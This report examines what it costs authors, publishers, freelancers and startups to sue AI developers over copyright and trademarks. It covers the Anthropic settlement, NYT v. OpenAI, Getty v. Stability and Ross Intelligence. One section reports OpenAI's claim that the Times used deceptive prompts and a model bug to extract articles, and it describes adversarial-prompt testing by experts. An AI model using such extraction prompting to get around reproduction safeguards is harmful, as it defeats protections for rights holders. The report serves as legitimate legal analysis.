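Martínez-Olguín overruled all the objections to the settlement, but some disputes have gone to the Ninth Circuit. Two law firms want a share of the fee award, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. Writer Beware reports that a class member also appealed on August 31 over the payments, the fees and the exclusion of unregistered books. The outcome of that appeal is unconfirmed.

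### Who got nothing

The settlement covers 482,460 works, about 7% of the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic downloaded. Many of those copies were duplicates, so a fairer comparison is with the five million different works that Anthropic estimated when it opposed the class. The settlement covers just under 10% of those. At the same price per work, paying for all five million would have cost about $15.5 billion.

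To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its owner also had to register it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. A novel published in 2012 and registered in 2018 misses the five-year limit. One published in 2020 and registered in 2023 meets that limit but still doesn't qualify, because by 2023 the three months had passed and Anthropic had finished downloading.

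These conditions follow from US copyright law. A work has copyright as soon as its author writes it down, but the owner can generally claim statutory damages and legal fees only if they register it before the infringement starts or within three months of publication. Registering within five years of publication also makes the certificate presumptive evidence of ownership, so the class did not have to prove ownership book by book. These rules made the class manageable, but they also kept many authors out of it.

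Authors often depend on their publishers to register their books. One author quoted by Writer Beware lost the payments for three books because a publisher had never registered them. The class definition excluded even lead plaintiff Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, because Anthropic had taken it from Books3 but not from the other two collections.

| Work outside the settlement | What its owner can still seek | Main difficulty |
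|---|---|---|
| American book registered after the download | Actual losses and the developer's related profits | No statutory damages or legal fees |
| American book never registered | The same, after registering | The owner cannot sue before registering |
| Foreign book never registered in the US | The same, without registering | A US suit may cost far more than the book's losses |
| Registered book found only in Books3 | Statutory damages, if registered in time | The owner needs a separate suit or another class |
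| Book that Anthropic bought and scanned | Damages, if another court rejects Alsup's view | Alsup held that the scanning and training were fair use |

Actual losses are hard to prove. A court might value a pirated book at the price of one e-book, or at the price of a license for AI training if the author could show what a developer would have paid. The owners of excluded books have kept their claims against Anthropic, but they generally must sue within three years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the copying.

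The most substantial objections to the settlement came from people outside the class, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). Martínez-Olguín ruled that they had no standing to object because the settlement did not affect their claims. Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, were among those who asked her to expand the list of works. Foreign owners could take part if they had registered their works in the United States in time, as Bloomsbury's share shows, but publishers that sell mainly in other countries have less reason to register there.

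Language was another problem. Laura Esquivel, a novelist who lives in Mexico, told the court she could not understand the notice and had received no Spanish translation. She first heard about the case from a friend, one day after the deadline to leave the class. She then had a stroke, and the judge let her leave the class after the deadline. The settlement's website is in English and French.

The settlement offered even less to visual artists, because the class covered only books. A photographer whose pictures Anthropic had copied from websites had no claim. Registration has also been an obstacle in a proposed class action that the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed in 2023 against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, companies that offered image generators. Later that year, Judge William Orrick dismissed McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims because they had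 not registered their images, but let Andersen continue with the works she had registered. Registration can be harder for an illustrator, who may post hundreds of pictures and have to register them without help, than for a novelist, who may publish one book in a year and have a publisher to register it.

### What remains undecided about training

Class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including copying for training. They can still sue over Claude's answers and over anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025. The company must destroy the pirated files unless it has a legal duty to preserve them, but it does not have to delete a model or license books in the future.

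In the agreement, Anthropic also states that it did not train any commercially released model on the LibGen or PiLiMi files. Alsup had found that the company used parts of both collections to train various models. Both can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially, but the case settled before a trial could examine the question.

No appeals court reviewed Alsup's decision that training was fair use. Other judges do not have to follow it, although developers can cite it in similar cases. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argues that Alsup gave too little weight to the effect on the market for the originals. If Alsup's view prevails, a developer can buy a used book for a few dollars, scan it and train a model on it, and the author receives no royalty. The $1.5 billion was a penalty for how Anthropic got the books,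 and it does not set a price for training on them.

### Meta's victory in Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Meta had also downloaded books from LibGen, and did so to train its Llama models. Chhabria wrote that these authors had "made the wrong arguments", and that training a model on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. No class had been certified, so the decision bound only the thirteen authors.

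The authors had argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta had deprived them of license fees. The evidence showed that Llama could produce only short snippets. Chhabria also rejected the argument about fees because it assumed that authors were entitled to be paid for training, which was what the case had to decide. He thought a stronger argument was that AI models can flood the market with competing books and reduce sales of human authors' work, but the authors had not made this claim in their complaint and offered almost no evidence for it.

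The authors' side showed signs of being short of resources early on. In September 2024, Chhabria criticized their lawyers for failing to move the case forward, and the large litigation firm Boies Schiller Flexner then joined them. Proving that AI-written books reduce sales would also take expensive expert work, since an economist would have to separate that effect from other changes in the book market.

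But by the time of the ruling, the authors had a major law firm and had paid experts to support the arguments they did make. Their choice of argument explains the loss better than a lack of money. That choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, because the theory Chhabria preferred was still new. The Copyright Office endorsed a version of it in May 2025, about a week after the hearing in Meta's case.

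A different argument might not have won before Alsup either. He rejected the same theory of market harm, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works. The authors who sued Anthropic also lost on training, and they got a settlement because Alsup judged the pirated library separately. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step toward training and therefore as fair use, leaving open only a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with other people while downloading them. The facts were not identical, since Anthropic had planned to keep its library forever, but if Chhabria had been assigned the Anthropic case, the same lawyers might have won much less.

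### Authors who sued separately

A total of 350 owners made valid requests to leave the Anthropic settlement, covering 1,802 works. According to Writer Beware, about 100 authors and publishers who had left were plaintiffs in a group of related lawsuits by July 2026. Each gave up about $3,127 per work for the chance of a larger award. If their lawyers take a third and they have a 60% chance of winning, they need an award of about $7,800 per work to come out ahead on average, before expenses. That is far below the statutory maximum but ten times the most common award.

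In December 2025, the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They chose not to file a class action, arguing that class settlements let developers settle valuable claims for too little money. This approach depends on finding lawyers who will accept the risk for a few plaintiffs, which is easier for well-known writers with registered books.

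Other authors still prefer to sue as a class. In autumn 2025, authors filed proposed class actions against Apple and Salesforce over pirated books, while authors' class claims against OpenAI and Microsoft continued in New York. It is unconfirmed whether another frontier developer has since settled with a class of authors.

The firms that represented the class against Anthropic, Lieff Cabraser and Susman Godfrey, also have cases against other AI companies. In Galanter's terms, they have become repeat players representing one-shotters. They know what to ask for in discovery, and their $101.6 million fee can help pay for the next case. They also have a reason to choose cases with registered works and wealthy defendants, so the authors the Anthropic settlement left out may remain unattractive clients.

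### The Copyright Claims Board

An author who cannot find a lawyer might turn to the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal that opened inside the US Copyright Office in 2022. Filing a claim costs $100, the two sides exchange few documents, and neither needs a lawyer. The board can award up to $30,000 per case.

In theory, the board is especially useful to authors who registered too late for statutory damages in federal court. It can award them up to $7,500 per work, with a limit of $15,000 per case. It can award up to $15,000 for each work registered in time.

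But the defendant can end the case by opting out within 60 days, without giving a reason. A frontier developer would have a strong incentive to do so. Paying one author $7,500 would cost less than a few days of its lawyers' time, but taking part would encourage thousands of others to file, and a win would set no precedent for the developer to use against them. Opting out costs the developer almost nothing, while the author loses the first $40 of the filing fee and the cost of serving the claim.

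The board is more useful against a small company or an individual who agrees to the process or misses the deadline to opt out. It has no publicly known ruling against a frontier developer over training data. If a developer opts out, the author can still sue in federal court, but a book registered too late will no longer qualify for statutory damages there.

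## What does it cost to prove a copyright claim against a developer?

An author who sues a developer in federal court has to prove that the developer copied her work, but most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. The best public measure of what it costs to get that evidence comes from The New York Times, a listed company that reports its spending on AI litigation every quarter. In December 2023, the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Judge Sidney Stein in New York now handles that suit together with similar ones by the Daily News and its sister papers, the online publisher Ziff Davis, and two nonprofit newsrooms, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting.

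### What the Times has spent

| Period | Reported cost of AI litigation | Share of the company's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10.8 million | 0.4% |
| 2025 | $13.3 million | 0.5% |
| January to September 2026 | $12.6 million | 0.6% |
| Total | $36.7 million | 0.5% |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 are sums of quarterly amounts. PPC Land (2026) reports $7.9 million for the first half of 2025 and $8.8 million for the first half of 2026. TheWrap's *The New York Times Tops 12 Million Subscribers for First Time* reports $2.4 million for the third quarter of 2025, and The New York Times Company's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports $3 million for the fourth. 久遠's *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (2026) reports the latest figure, $3.8 million for the third quarter of 2026.

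The New York Times's reported total for all its AI lawsuits is about 61 times AIPLA's median cost for taking the largest kind of copyright case through trial, and the Times has not reached trial. The comparison is rough because AIPLA's estimate covers a single copyright, while the Times's total probably includes its December 2025 suit against Perplexity.

The New York Times can afford its AI litigation. *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026) puts the company's net income for the third quarter of 2026 at $97.4 million, about 26 times what it spent on AI litigation in those months. Tax savings also offset part of the cost. The New York Times Company (2026) put its AI litigation costs for the first quarter at $4.2 million before tax and $3.1 million after tax. A freelancer with little taxable income would save much less.

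### Searching the training data

Only the developer knows exactly what it trained on. According to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the company used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public index of billions of web pages, and built more datasets from other websites. Anyone can check whether Common Crawl visited a particular site, but outsiders cannot tell which pages OpenAI's filter kept or what went into the other datasets.

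During discovery, the newspapers' lawyers searched the data on machines OpenAI provided, and had spent more than 150 hours doing so by November 2024, according to TechYes' *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). At $525 an hour, the average rate in AIPLA's survey, 150 hours would cost $78,750, which is 63% of the median cost of a whole small copyright case.

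OpenAI's engineers then erased some of the search results. The newspapers said they recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names they needed to show where OpenAI had used their articles. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* attributes the erasure to a setup change the Times had requested and says no data was lost because the Times could run its searches again. Even if OpenAI is right, the Times had to pay people to repeat the work.

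Authors suing OpenAI agreed in 2024 to inspect its training data at the company's San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access and without bringing recording devices. An author whose only lawyer works in another city would also have to pay for the lawyer's travel.

### Millions of ChatGPT conversations

The Times also wanted to find out how often ChatGPT gave its users copied text. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep conversation logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. The order to keep new conversations ended that September. According to OpenAI, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute narrowed to a sample of 20 million, which Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that nearly all the users in the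 sample had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but it lost its appeal to Stein in January 2026 and complied.

According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text. She also ordered it to hand over parts of its president Greg Brockman's journal.

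OpenAI says its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the plaintiffs' articles in the sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and that the plaintiffs' own experts found similar or lower rates. The news organizations are suing over 10.8 million works, so OpenAI's count amounts to one match for every 450,000 works. At that rate, a freelancer with 40 articles should expect to find none, although ChatGPT may be more likely to repeat a famous article than an obscure one.

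A freelancer might not get the logs anyway. Federal judges limit discovery to what is proportional to the case, weighing the amount at stake, the importance of the evidence, each side's resources and who has access to the information. She could point to OpenAI's wealth and its control of the evidence, but a judge is unlikely to order the company to produce 20 million conversations for a $30,000 claim.

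### Did the Times "hack" ChatGPT?

Before it had any of this evidence, the Times had to show in its complaint that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles, so it attached an exhibit with 100 examples. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss several claims and alleged that the Times had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products. According to BTW Media, OpenAI alleged that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts, excerpts from its own articles, a bug in the model and deceptive prompts to get those examples. OpenAI also said that such prompts broke its terms of use.

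The Times called OpenAI's hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false" and said it had only given the model the opening words or sentences of its articles to see whether the model would continue them. The Times had used OpenAI's product to look for evidence of copying, and OpenAI did not deny copying the articles.

The court never decided whether this was hacking. In April 2025, Stein dismissed some of the Times's claims but let the main copyright claims continue, including one that OpenAI had contributed to its users' infringement. He had no reason at that stage to rule on how the newspaper obtained its examples. OpenAI is not publicly known to have sued the Times under the CFAA or for breaching OpenAI's terms.

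To learn how the Times had obtained the material in its exhibit, OpenAI asked Judge Wang in March 2026 for the prompts and outputs behind it and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Her decision is unconfirmed. Court rules often protect the work of a consultant whom lawyers hire to prepare a case, but a freelancer who tested the model herself would be a witness, and OpenAI could question her under oath about every prompt.

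Both sides later ran similar tests as part of the lawsuit. OpenAI's expert sent more than 9,400 "adversarial" prompts aimed at 19 articles and got back an average of 2.3% of their text. Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models that are not public. According to OpenAI, these prompts produced partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per prompt, 250 million prompts would cost $250,000, not including the experts' fees.

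A freelancer has to do her testing before she sues, and OpenAI could close her account before she finishes. Few developers would want the publicity of suing her, but the accusation against the Times shows that they may use her testing against her in their defense.

### The state of the case

OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organizations all asked Judge Stein for summary judgment on September 4, 2026. The news organizations answered the two companies' motions in October with a 76-page brief, which PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes. They argue that OpenAI copied whole articles for the same purpose as the originals, to deliver news, and that OpenAI's own experts admitted the models did not need news to work well. No ruling is publicly known as of early December.

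OpenAI has powerful supporters in its copyright case against the New York Times. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes filings by technology trade groups, library associations, law professors and a venture capital firm. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the Justice Department told Judge Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability. OpenAI chose which briefs to quote and left out one from the Wikimedia Foundation, which agreed that training was probably fair use but argued that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not.

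One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT has harmed the publishers' business. An economist hired by OpenAI compared how people used the plaintiffs' websites before and after they adopted ChatGPT, and found no effect. He had too little data to do this for The Intercept or the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he looked at their overall traffic, which is less convincing because many other things affect it. A freelancer's website would have even less data. The plaintiffs reply that the defendants must prove there was no harm. If Judge Stein agrees, a small claimant would be spared much of the expense of proving it.

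Discovery gave the Times evidence that no outsider could have found. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in messages unsealed in September 2026 that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". But much of the evidence is still secret. PPC Land reports that the public versions of the September filings omit traffic figures and revenue comparisons. A later plaintiff with no access to the sealed record might have to pay to uncover the same facts.

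Each side has also accused the other of dishonesty about evidence. In July 2026, the Times and 16 other media organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). The outcome is unconfirmed. OpenAI accuses the Times of deleting records of the newspaper's use of OpenAI's models. In October, OpenAI also persuaded the court to exclude a study after pointing out that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded it without disclosing it. A small plaintiff would have to keep and search her own records and answer motions like these.

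The possible award explains why the Times keeps paying for its lawsuit. The plaintiffs want statutory damages for each article, and at the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, 10.8 million works would bring $8.1 billion. US copyright law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work for this purpose, so OpenAI could argue that each newspaper issue counts only once. A century of daily issues would then bring the Times a minimum of about $27 million, less than it has already spent. Even that minimum is more than a freelancer with 40 articles could hope to win.

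### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 for using its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had unusually good evidence of copying, because some generated images contained distorted versions of its watermark. But Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, told CNBC in May 2025 that the company was spending "millions and millions of dollars" on one case and could not afford to pursue every infringement it found.

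Tobitt (2025) reports that by the end of the June 2025 trial, Getty had dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, so proving that Stability had used the photographs was not enough. Getty also dropped its claim over the images the model generated, since Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that a related claim about Getty's database depended on the abandoned claims and ended with them.

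The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an illegal copy that someone else may have made abroad. On November 4, 2025, Justice Joanna Smith rejected it because the model does not store copies of the photographs it was trained on. She found limited trademark infringement over the watermarks in early versions. Getty received permission to appeal on secondary infringement, but Stability did not receive it on the trademarks, according to Mondaq. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in the week of November 9, 2026, and no decision is publicly known.

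Photographers could not pool their claims in that case. One company tried to represent about 50,000 people who licensed their pictures through Getty, but Smith refused to allow it in January 2025, partly because no one could tell who belonged to the group without first deciding whose copyright Stability had infringed. A photographer suing alone in England would also risk having to pay Stability's legal costs if she lost.

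Getty has also sued Stability in the United States. It filed in Delaware in 2023, argued with Stability for more than two years over whether the court had jurisdiction, and moved the case to California in August 2025. Getty therefore paid for two lawsuits over the same model before any court had ruled on whether the training was legal.

### How much do disclosure rules help?

Rules that make developers describe their training data could save plaintiffs some of this cost. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how much data they contain, whether they include copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Developers do not have to list individual works, and the law sets no penalty for omissions. xAI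 sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets.

The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training data for general-purpose models on the European market. In the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies can list only the top 5%, up to 1,000 domains. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

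The European list is much more useful to the Times than to a freelancer, because a large news site is likely to be in the top 10% and a personal website is not. A freelancer who writes for a big site can learn that the developer scraped the site, but not whether it took her articles. The summaries could help her decide whom to sue and make her complaint more plausible, but she would still need discovery to prove that the developer copied particular works. Neither rule would have solved Getty's problem, because neither requires a developer to disclose where it trained the model.

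### A freelancer's likely recovery

Suppose a freelance journalist has published 40 articles on her own website, and a developer used all of them for training:

| Cost or recovery | Amount |
|---|---|
| 150 hours of searching training data, at AIPLA's average rate | $78,750 |
| A small copyright suit through trial, at AIPLA's median | $125,000 |
| 40 articles registered in time, at the ordinary minimum | $30,000 |
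| 40 articles at the price per work in the Anthropic settlement, before fees | $124,360 |
| 40 unregistered articles, at an invented license fee of $50 each | $2,000 |

A lawyer who took a third of a $30,000 award would earn $10,000, which covers 19 hours of work at the average rate. A jury could award the plaintiff up to $1.2 million without finding willful infringement, but the most common award per work is the statutory minimum. Winning also depends on fair use, and Judges Alsup and Chhabria each ruled for the developer on whether training was fair use.

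An author can improve her position cheaply by registering her work early. The US Copyright Office lets her register up to 50 short online works together for $65 if she published them within three months of each other. Registering in time would let her ask for legal fees if she won, but the judge could refuse, and could order her to pay the developer's fees if she lost. If she wrote the works for a newspaper that bought all the rights, the newspaper would own the claim.

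### Licensing instead of suing

Large publishers can also sell developers permission to use their work. In 2025, the Times signed a multiyear AI licensing deal with Amazon, which The Wall Street Journal reported was worth $20 million to $25 million a year. At that rate, one year's income would more than cover what the Times spent on AI litigation in 2025. The Journal put News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years. OpenAI lists over 20 publications as partners, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast and Vox Media. In June 2026, Getty made a deal that lets OpenAI display its pictures. Gould (2026) questions whether such deals treat artists fairly in *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*

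A license is worth more to a developer if the alternative is an expensive lawsuit. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) notes that a win for OpenAI and Microsoft could weaken publishers' power to charge for their content. Developers might still pay for recent news or for material behind a paywall. But a freelancer with 40 articles can't threaten a $36.7 million lawsuit, and negotiating a contract for the articles could cost more than they are worth to the developer.

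Some individuals receive licensing offers through a company that represents many of them. In November 2024, HarperCollins offered some nonfiction authors $2,500 per book to let a technology company train on their work for three years. The publisher would receive the same amount, and authors could refuse. The offer was about $940 more than the author's half of a typical payment from the Anthropic settlement, and authors didn't have to sue to get it, but it was open only to those whose books HarperCollins had chosen.

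## How do startups fare in court against much larger companies?

A startup usually has more money than a freelance journalist, but a lawsuit can ruin it sooner because investors may refuse to fund it until the case ends. The legal research company Ross Intelligence closed less than a year after Thomson Reuters, a much larger company, sued it. Ross was the AI developer, and Thomson Reuters owned the text that Ross had copied.

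### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its main competitor was Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters service whose editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the points of law in each opinion. Ross hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages graded by how well they answered it. LegalEase and its subcontractor based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, according to Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*.

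Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in Delaware in May 2020. That December, Ross announced that it would close at the end of January 2021. It said the suit had stopped it from raising more money or finding a buyer, and that it could no longer afford to operate. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, calls the company bankrupt, but a formal bankruptcy is unconfirmed.

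A lawsuit can hurt a startup more by driving away investors than by adding legal bills. A hypothetical startup with $3 million in the bank that spends $200,000 a month more than it earns can last 15 months. A lawsuit that costs $50,000 a month shortens that to 12 months, and free lawyers would restore the lost three. But if no one will invest until a judge rules, and the ruling takes 57 months, as it did for Ross, the startup needs $14.25 million to last that long, or $11.4 million with free lawyers.

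The case continued after Ross closed. In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas decided that a jury should hear the fair use question, but he reversed himself in February 2025, as the ABA Journal reported. He held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. He found that two of the four fair use factors favored Ross, but he gave the most weight to the effect on Thomson Reuters' market.

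The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware and neighboring states, upheld Judge Bibas's ruling on September 29, 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched to it. The appeal covered only part of the dispute, so the case can still go back to Bibas.

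Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) welcomes the appeal ruling on behalf of copyright owners. But Ross's system only retrieved existing passages and did not write new text, so OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that its own case is different. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording if there are only a few ways to express an idea. Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language, so there may be few ways to write an accurate headnote.

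Thomson Reuters won, so its suit was not baseless. But Ross closed four years before any judge ruled that its copying was unlawful, and winning the appeal would not have revived the business. Anthropic, by contrast, lost an early ruling over pirated books, paid $1.5 billion and kept selling Claude.

Ross Intelligence continued to defend itself in court after it shut down, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association supported its appeal, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. It is unconfirmed who has been paying Ross's lawyers.

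### Three disputes with OpenAI over names

Small companies have done better against OpenAI in trademark cases. A trademark is a name or sign that identifies who makes a product. Its owner can stop others from using a similar one if customers are likely to confuse the two.

| Case | First order | Later orders | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| iyO v. OpenAI | Against OpenAI in June 2025, about a month after it announced the "io" business | Upheld in December 2025; longer injunction in April 2026 | Injunction in force; in 2025 the trial was set for January 2028 |
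| Cameo v. OpenAI | Against OpenAI in November 2025, 24 days after the complaint | Extended in December; longer injunction in February 2026 | Injunction in force; OpenAI dropped its appeal in April 2026 |
| OpenAI v. Ravine | Against Ravine in early 2024, about six months after the complaint | Upheld in November 2024; permanent injunction in July 2025 | Ravine appealed in August 2025; no ruling is publicly known |

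iyO makes a voice-controlled computer without a screen. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying io, a hardware startup cofounded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion. iyO sued, saying that OpenAI had refused to stop using the name and that investors had lost interest because of the confusion, Fortune (2025) reported. After the first order, OpenAI removed the name from its website.

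In September 2025, iyO failed to show that OpenAI had violated the order. The following February, OpenAI said it had dropped the "io" name and asked to postpone the next hearing until January 2027. Judge Trina Thompson called the request a "red flag" because the postponed hearing would have come about a month before OpenAI might launch a device, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s ‘io’ Move Is ‘Red Flag’ in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026). She granted the injunction in April 2026. According to 9to5Mac, she reasoned that the injunction would make no difference to OpenAI if it had no plans to use the name, and would protect iyO if it did.

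iyO has also accused OpenAI, Ive and others of stealing trade secrets, MacTech (2026) reports. It added that claim in March 2026. Proving it will be harder than showing that "io" sounds like "iyO", and probably much more expensive.

Cameo sells personalized videos by celebrities. OpenAI gave the same name to a feature of its video generator, Sora, that put real people into AI-generated videos. Cameo sued on October 28, 2025, and Judge Eumi Lee temporarily blocked OpenAI from using the name on November 21, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporarily Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ in Sora IP Lawsuit* (2025). OpenAI renamed the feature "Characters". It appealed the injunction that followed in February, then dropped the appeal because it had closed Sora, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of ‘Cameo’ Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026). OpenAI said it had closed Sora to simplify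 its products, so the closure may have had nothing to do with Cameo's suit.

Guy Ravine bought the domain open.ai months before OpenAI existed, and applied to register "Open AI" as a trademark on the day OpenAI announced its founding. After OpenAI released an image generator and a chatbot, he launched similar products under the name "Open AI". OpenAI sued him and his company, Open Artificial Intelligence, in August 2023. He countersued, claiming the name was his.

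Ravine's evidence against OpenAI was weak. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *OpenAI, Inc. v. Open Artificial Intelligence, Inc.*, the product he had shown the trademark office did not exist when he applied, and one of his employees had written all 40 comments on it. A later tool had at most 37 American users. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers canceled his registration for fraud and permanently barred him from using the name. Ravine had outside funding from Tom Gruber, a co-creator of Apple's Siri, so the lack of real users explains his defeat better than a lack of money.

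The strength of each name also mattered. "Open AI" describes a product, and the law protects a descriptive name only once customers associate it with one company. Ravine could not show that customers associated "Open AI" with him. The Ninth Circuit considered "iyO" a strong name, and Lee rejected OpenAI's argument that "cameo" merely describes the feature.

### Why an early injunction can help a small claimant

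iyO and Cameo both started with a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that normally lasts up to 14 days. They then obtained preliminary injunctions, which last until the case ends unless the court changes them. A judge can grant either before most discovery has taken place, so the claimant avoids one of the most expensive stages of a lawsuit until after it has won something useful.

Timing also helps a small claimant when the larger company is about to launch a product, because that company has advertisements, packaging and web pages to change, and each week of uncertainty makes planning harder. Changing a name is still much cheaper than redesigning a product, so OpenAI could comply and continue its business. A small claimant is more likely to get a quick result if complying would cost the developer little.

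A startup that wins an early injunction may not receive any money. Neither iyO nor Cameo is publicly known to have received damages from OpenAI. If OpenAI never uses a disputed name again, it has little reason to pay for permission. The startup must continue the lawsuit to seek compensation for past harm, and iyO may have to wait until 2028 for a trial.

A claimant also needs lawyers who can act quickly. Mintz, the firm that represented iyO, lists seven lawyers on the matter and describes restraining orders in trademark cases as "rare". Before granting an injunction, a judge can make the claimant post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If the bond is large, a small company might not be able to afford an injunction.

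Early orders favor the side that can prove its claim quickly, which is not always the smaller side. OpenAI also used a preliminary injunction against Ravine.

### What the claimant has to show

To get a court order against a defendant before trial, a claimant normally has to persuade the judge of four things: it will probably win, it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, this harm outweighs any the order would do to the defendant, and the order would not hurt the public interest. In the Ninth Circuit's *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc.* (2025), three judges explained why iyO had met the first two requirements.

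In iyO's dispute with OpenAI, the judges used an eight-part test for confusion between names. The most important parts favored iyO, because the names sound the same and both companies planned to replace traditional computers with a more natural way of using AI. OpenAI's fame strengthened iyO's claim, which relied on "reverse confusion", where customers assume that a small company's products come from a better-known company that has adopted its name.

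OpenAI objected that it would not release a product for at least a year. The judges replied that the company had a working prototype and that its announcement video might itself be an infringing advertisement. iyO could make the argument about the video without seeing the prototype.

If the owner of a registered trademark is likely to win its case, federal law presumes that it will suffer irreparable harm, although the defendant can try to disprove this. iyO also had statements from its chief executive and investors that OpenAI's launch had endangered iyO's fundraising. A startup that sues can thus use the loss of investors, which can destroy a startup that is sued, to help it obtain a court order.

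The order was narrow, so OpenAI could still use "io" for products unlike iyO's audio computer. The judges did not publish their decision as a precedent, so other courts don't have to follow it.

Law360's *OpenAI's 'Astra' Name Causes 'Reverse Confusion,' Co. Says* reports that a California software company sued OpenAI in October 2026 over the name of OpenAI's Astra model, saying the launch made the company look like a copycat. It is unconfirmed whether the company has sought or received an early injunction.

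### Why safety and data claims seldom fit

In March 2025, Judge Lee, who later ruled for Cameo, refused to stop Anthropic from training its models on song lyrics owned by Universal Music and other publishers. She found the publishers' request too broad and was not convinced that they would suffer irreparable harm. They could afford good lawyers, so their defeat had more to do with the type of claim than with their resources.

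Copyright owners seeking an injunction in the Ninth Circuit do not get the presumption of irreparable harm that trademark owners get. If a developer could have bought a license, it can argue that money would compensate for the harm. The owner may also not learn of the training until it has finished, and usually needs discovery to prove the copying. An order to withdraw or retrain a model would cost the developer far more than an order to rename a feature.

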